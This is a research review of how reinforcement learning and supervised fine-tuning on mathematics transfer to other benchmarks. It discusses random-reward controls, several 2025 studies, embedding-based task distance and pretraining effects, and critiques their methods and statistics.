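On Qwen2.5-Math-7B and MATH-500, a 20-point gain over the untrained model was not evidence that a reward contained useful information. Tests on Llama and OLMo2 revealed this problem. Partly wrong rewards can also look harmless on Qwen. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% when none were. Llama-3.1-8B's performance collapsed when 30% were reversed.

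MATH-500 has the same subject and format as the training problems, so it is near out-of-distribution at most. The size of the random-reward gain therefore can't be assumed to hold on MMLU, BBH, AGIEval or GPQA, which these experiments did not use. Researchers can still run the same check on these benchmarks by training a second copy of the model with random rewards, keeping everything else the same, and testing both copies. Only the difference between their scores is evidence that the real reward helped, and each reward condition needs several training runs.

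Memorised answers are the greatest risk for AGIEval, which shares a source with MATH-500. MMLU questions may have leaked as well, but remembering mathematics problems would not help a model answer questions about law. The completion test would be harder to interpret on BBH because many of its puzzles follow a template, so a model could guess the missing words without having seen the question.

Changes in a model's habits or answer format could affect its score on any of the four benchmarks. If training on mathematics with random rewards only taught a model to finish its answers in a readable form, its BBH score could still rise considerably. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, a gap the size of the 7.7 points between correct and random rewards on MATH-500 would be within the margin of error, so a comparison with random rewards might not show whether correct rewards helped more.

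## Models trained on mathematics and tested on distant tasks

Reinforcement learning on mathematics tends to raise scores on other mathematics and on programming, but its effect on law, medicine and finance varies between models. The effect of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also depends on how long training lasts and how good the example solutions are. Researchers have studied these effects on tasks that differ from the training data in several ways, including subject, wording and the number of reasoning steps.

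### Eighteen models and their starting points

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models with the versions their developers had started from. The developers had used reinforcement learning to train some of the models on mathematics and others on subjects such as code or finance. The 16 tests covered mathematics, programming and what the paper calls knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes medicine, law and finance.

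On average, the 18 models gained 2.87 points on tests from their training subjects and lost 3.19 points on the others. Eight got worse in their own subjects, and six improved outside them. The average gain depends on two programming models, which rose by 30.1 and 25.0 points, while the other 16 models lost an average of 0.2 points in their own subjects. The starting versions of the two programming models scored only 0.5% and 5.0% on the programming test MBPP, so training may have mainly taught them to give usable answers.

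Results can diverge widely within one model, as they do for Skywork-o1-Open-Llama-3.1-8B. Its developers trained it on mathematics and code, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 46.4 | 79.8 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 76.6 | 88.8 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 64.0 | 78.0 |
| LegalBench | Law | 61.1 | 33.9 |
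| FinBench | Finance | 31.6 | 17.6 |
| TabFact | Checking statements against tables | 64.2 | 7.1 |
| MedQA | Medicine | 26.6 | 2.5 |

The TabFact and MedQA scores after training are far below chance, so many of the answers were probably unreadable. The same problem may explain part of the drop in the law score. A user would still notice the difference, but the lower scores are weak evidence that the model lost its knowledge of these subjects.

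### Training on one subject at a time

Released models differ in their data, algorithms and settings, so Hu and colleagues also trained their own. They trained each one from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, using GRPO on 40,000 problems from a single area (mathematics, code or knowledge-intensive questions).

The mathematics-trained model gained 3.13 points in mathematics and lost an average of 1.81 points on the 12 other tests. That published average gives more weight to tests with more questions. If each test counted equally, the average would be a gain of about 0.5 points. The model's score rose on eight of the 12 tests. It gained 3.7 points on HumanEval and 4.0 on MBPP, while its LegalBench score hardly changed. The only losses of more than a point were on MedQA, from 26.1% to 23.3%, and FinBench, from 52.0% to 44.7%.

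The FinBench score also fell after training on code, to 47.2%, and after training on knowledge-intensive questions, to 41.4%, so the cause may be something the three runs shared, such as their settings, rather than the mathematics. Training on knowledge-intensive questions slightly raised the mathematics scores but lowered the average on knowledge-intensive tests, so training in a broad subject area doesn't guarantee higher scores in that area.

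The result was different for a second starting model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which gained 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 points elsewhere after the same kind of mathematics training. Its MedQA score rose from 20.1% to 53.5%, but its MBPP score fell from 56.1% to 39.5%. The MedQA gain probably came from better use of existing knowledge or better presentation of answers.

The two models differed in whether their scores on distant tests rose or fell. That matters more here than the gap between the change in mathematics and the change on the other tests. The paper treats the models as similar because this gap was about 5 points for both, but a model that gained 15 points in mathematics and 10 elsewhere would have the same gap, and most people would call that good transfer.

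The team's tests also overstate statistical significance, because they count 16 answers to each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems as 480 independent results.

### Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open reasoning models and concluded that the training method best predicted whether their mathematical gains spread. They divided the tests into mathematics, other reasoning (including GPQA Diamond) and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. For each group, they averaged the relative gains, where a rise from 40% to 50% counts as 25%. They then calculated a transferability index:

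index = 100 × average relative gain on the distant group / average relative gain in mathematics.

On tasks that need little reasoning, all nine SFT models in the detailed results have a negative index, while five of the six reinforcement learning models have a positive one. But seven of the nine SFT models started from versions that could already follow instructions, while all six reinforcement learning models started from base models. The SFT models therefore had more room to get worse on these tasks, and the reinforcement learning models had more room to improve.

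Huan and colleagues removed this difference in a controlled experiment by training copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, the larger Qwen3-32B wrote solutions either with or without long reasoning, and the team kept only those with correct answers. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers.

| Test | Before | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, no long reasoning | Reinforcement learning |
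|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning raised all six scores. SFT with long reasoning did nearly as well on GPQA Diamond, scoring 1.8 points lower, or about four questions. It did much worse on programming and following instructions, so a researcher whose only distant test was GPQA would have missed most of the difference between the methods. The HaluEval scores after SFT are too low to measure knowledge, as they were in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues.

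The transferability index exaggerates how broadly the gains from reinforcement learning spread. The relative gain on ACPBench was 511%, about 87% of the total relative gain on the four other reasoning tests. The low starting score is doubtful, because Cheng and colleagues measured 54.3% for the same base model, which would make the relative gain only about 20%. CoQA, a conversation test in the third group, has a similar influence on the index, with a score that rose from 10.0% to 28.2%.

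### Learning from the model's own answers

Huan and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to the source of the training answers. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers (on-policy training), so small changes may be enough to make the good ones common. SFT trains the model to imitate another model's sentences, including many that it would rarely have written. This requires changing more of the model's behaviour, and some of the changes may spread to unrelated tasks.

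Their measurements fit this account. On IFEval, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after SFT without long reasoning. They also had each trained model write answers and checked how highly the original model ranked the same tokens. The rank differed by about 1 place on average after reinforcement learning and by 10.6 places after the same SFT.

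One request was for a resignation email to a boss. Reinforcement learning changed the rank of only 14 tokens in the answer, while SFT changed the rank of 158, including many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively". The SFT model had started to deliberate over a task that hardly needed it, which may be one reason it followed instructions less well.

Their comparison of the models' internal activity before and after training fits less well. On the tasks that need little reasoning, the average shift was 36.9 for reinforcement learning and 38.2 for SFT with long reasoning, but the average scores were 53.2% and 21.1%. A difference of 1.3 in the average shift is unlikely to explain a 32-point gap in scores.

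SFT and reinforcement learning also differed in learning rate, not only in the source of the answers. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was 50 times higher for SFT. SFT on the model's own correct answers would be a more direct test. If it preserved the other abilities as well as reinforcement learning did, the source of the answers would be the likely cause of the difference.

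### When supervised fine-tuning transfers

According to Ren and colleagues, some reported failures of SFT came from stopping training too early. Huan and colleagues had trained for one and a half passes through their examples. Ren and colleagues used the same base model, the same larger model to write solutions, and about 20,000 mathematics problems. After one pass, they found a similar pattern of large gains in mathematics, limited gains in science and programming, and worse instruction following.

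They then continued training to eight passes. Several scores fell at first but recovered and ended above their starting points. IFEval finished at 68.9%, up from 64.2% before training, and MMLU-Pro at 74.4%, up from 61.8%. Answers became much longer early in training, when scores were often at their lowest, and then shorter as scores recovered. The early answers tended to repeat unproductive approaches.

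Two training runs with 640 updates each tested whether repetition or the number of updates mattered. One went through about 2,500 problems eight times, and the other through about 20,000 once. The first scored 59.9% on GPQA Diamond and the second 46.8%, a gap of about 26 questions. On MMLU-Pro, the scores were 73.6% and 70.5%. Repeating a smaller set of long solutions worked better than going through a larger set once, although eight passes through all 20,000, with larger batches, did best.

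Good transfer also required good training solutions and a capable starting model. Eight passes of training on lower-quality solutions reduced Qwen3-14B's IFEval score to 52.8% and its MMLU-Pro score to 59.0%. Smaller models gained little or got worse even with the good solutions, and seemed to copy the length of the reasoning without its useful habits. Training on long reasoning also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, an effect that none of the four benchmarks would show.

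These results show that SFT on mathematics can transfer, but not that it transfers as well as reinforcement learning. On GPQA Diamond, the best SFT model scored 63.3%, compared with 57.7% for Huan and colleagues' reinforcement learning model, but the two were trained on different problems, the SFT model for 640 updates and the reinforcement learning model for 140. A fair comparison would have to give each method the training length and settings that suit it.

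### Distance measured from the text

The studies so far judge distance by subject. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, measured it from the text of the problems. (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues who studied random rewards.)

They first showed why a test close to the training data can reveal too little. They used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the training problems of MATH and another on the test problems. On the test, the first copy scored 74.04% and the second 74.00%, up from 68.80% before training, so seeing the test problems in advance gave no advantage. When they instead used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on written solutions, the copy trained on the test problems scored 64.20%, while the copy trained on the training problems scored 42.00%.

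The paper concludes that unseen problems from the same source no longer measure how well reinforcement learning generalises. But a reward gives the model much less information than a written solution does, so the model may memorise little during reinforcement learning. The equal scores would then reflect how the method learns rather than a fault in the test. SFT on the training problems also left the model well below its starting score, so this was not a good example of SFT.

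To test the effect of distance, Chen and colleagues followed these steps:

1. Convert 44,785 problems into embeddings, lists of numbers that a program computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. Sort the problems into three clusters of similar embeddings.
3. Choose one cluster and take the 2,000 problems nearest its centre as training data.
4. Rank the remaining 42,785 problems by their distance from the centre of those 2,000.
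5. Divide the ranking into five equal groups and draw 80 test problems from each.

For two embeddings *u* and *v*, the cosine distance is

*d* = 1 − *u*·*v* / (|*u*| |*v*|).

The cosine distance between two lists of numbers is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. For example, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine distance of 0.2.

The team then trained two models on the 2,000 problems with reinforcement learning. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

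| Distance from the training problems | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Closest fifth | +2.25 | +7.25 |
| Second | +1.25 | +6.50 |
| Third | 0.00 | +5.00 |
| Fourth | −1.00 | +1.25 |
| Farthest fifth | −3.75 | −2.50 |

For both models, the gains shrink with each step away from mathematics. If distance had no effect, five results would fall in descending order by chance once in 120 times. The models answered the same problems, so their results aren't independent, but the trend is fairly convincing.

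The evidence that training did harm is much weaker. The losses in the farthest group amount to two problems for the larger model and three for the smaller one. If training changed the answers to ten of the 80 problems, the 95% margin of error would be about 8 points. The results include fractions of a problem, which suggests that the team averaged several attempts, but averaging would only partly reduce that margin. The gains could also shrink in the farther groups because those groups contain harder problems, or problems that the untrained model already solved.

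### Wording and skill

Even the farthest of these problems may not be far out-of-distribution in the usual sense. The paper's appendix describes all the problems as mathematics, but the main text says they came from the benchmarks used earlier in the study, which include a medical exam. If the appendix is right, the experiment measured distance almost entirely within mathematics.

Embeddings also reflect what a text is about more directly than what a solver has to do. "Find the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100" and "Find the sum of the prime numbers from 1 to 100" have nearly the same wording, but the first can be solved with a short formula, 100 × 101 / 2, while the second requires finding the primes. A question about a train's speed and one about a factory's hourly output may need the same division but share few words.

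In another experiment, Chen and colleagues changed a rule in each problem and told the model to use the new one. In one problem, a car travels 120 km in 2 hours, and speed is defined as time divided by distance. The correct answer is 1/60, but the model used the usual rule and answered 60. After reinforcement learning on MATH, the larger model scored 74.80% on ordinary problems and 41.20% on altered ones. An altered problem may be worded almost the same as the original, but solving it requires setting aside a familiar rule. The comparison doesn't include the model before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that the training caused this weakness.

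Large differences in subject can also matter less than embeddings would suggest. In an experiment by Ren and colleagues, training on Countdown, an arithmetic game, raised GPQA Diamond scores. Checking intermediate results and trying another approach can help with both tasks.

Hu and colleagues tried to measure such similarities directly. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 tasks and GPT-4o label each step of its reasoning as planning, checking, carrying out an operation and so on. They then compared how often each type occurred in different subjects, using the Jeffreys divergence:

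*J* = Σ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ) ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the shares of step type *i* in the two subjects. With only two types, shares of 60% and 40% in one subject and 40% and 60% in the other would give about 0.16.

The divergence was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge-intensive tasks, and 0.69 between code and knowledge-intensive tasks. This fits the better transfer from mathematics to code. But the labels are so broad that multiplying two numbers and applying a legal rule could both count as carrying out an operation. Two subjects can therefore have a low divergence and still require different skills.

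### Difficulty and exposure during pretraining

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) avoided the problem of unknown pretraining data by training small models from scratch. Each model had 100 million parameters and learned from computer-generated word problems, for instance about the numbers of animals in zoos. The researchers could set the number of arithmetic operations in a problem separately from its story.

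The model was pretrained on problems with 2 to 10 operations. The team then trained it with GRPO on problems from one of four difficulty ranges and tested it on problems with up to 20 operations. An answer counted only if its steps were correct too. The team measured ordinary accuracy and pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts is correct.

Reinforcement learning raised ordinary accuracy on problems with 2 to 10 operations, but not pass@128. The model became more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range, raised pass@128 by up to 42% on those problems and harder ones. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations helped little, because the model almost never solved one and so had few correct answers to learn from.

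A second experiment varied the story in the problems. In pretraining, the model saw many zoo problems, some with up to 20 operations, but only the simplest problems about teachers and schools. Reinforcement learning then used equal numbers of both. The model learned the longer school problems well if school problems had made up at least 1% of the pretraining data, but failed to learn them if they had made up almost none of it.

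Zhang and colleagues argue that these results reconcile conflicting findings about reinforcement learning. Studies that find no new abilities often test mathematics and code, which pretraining covers heavily, while those that find large gains often use tasks that are rare in pretraining data. The experiment supports this for arithmetic, where an extra operation clearly makes a problem harder. The 1% threshold may not hold for larger models or other subjects.

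It is also less clear what the results imply for a mathematics-trained model tested on law, because half of the reinforcement learning problems in the second experiment used the new story, whereas mathematics training contains no law. The result still suggests that pretraining has to supply the basic elements of a subject before later training can build on them. This would help explain why the same mathematics training improves science scores in one model and not in another.

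### Where the results agree and conflict

The most consistent result is transfer from mathematics to programming. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, LiveCodeBench scores rose from 17.5% to 20.3% in Hu and colleagues' main experiment and from 29.7% to 40.6% in Huan and colleagues'. Long SFT on good solutions raised scores from 37.5% to 55.1% in Ren and colleagues' tests. Short SFT lowered scores in the controlled comparison, so even this transfer depends on how the model is trained.

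Hu and colleagues are much more pessimistic about reinforcement learning than Huan and colleagues. The difference in starting models may explain part of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues' main model had already learned to reason at length, while Huan and colleagues started from a base model that could gain a lot from learning to present its answers. Hu and colleagues also tested on law and finance, while Huan and colleagues tested on graduate science and planning.

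Results also differ on longer training. In a follow-up reinforcement learning run by Hu and colleagues, the average loss outside mathematics grew from 0.31 points after 100 updates to 1.47 after 1,200. Ren and colleagues, who used SFT, found that distant scores recovered with more training. Both results may be right, since the training methods differ. After one pass through the data, the model from Hu and colleagues' follow-up run scored 72.6% on MATH-500, while the model from their main run scored 87.1%. This gap is unexplained, but either the runs varied a great deal or the team scored them differently.

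Only two of the five studies used any of the four benchmarks or their variants, as the table shows.

| Study | What makes a task distant | Which of the four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Subject and type of reasoning | None |
| Huan and colleagues | Subject and need for reasoning | GPQA Diamond |
| Ren and colleagues | Subject | GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro |
| Chen and colleagues | Distance between embeddings | None |
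| Zhang and colleagues | Number of operations and type of story | None |

None of these studies used BBH or AGIEval as a distant test. Chen and colleagues tested their models on LogiQA, which supplies two of AGIEval's tasks, but had first trained them on LogiQA questions.
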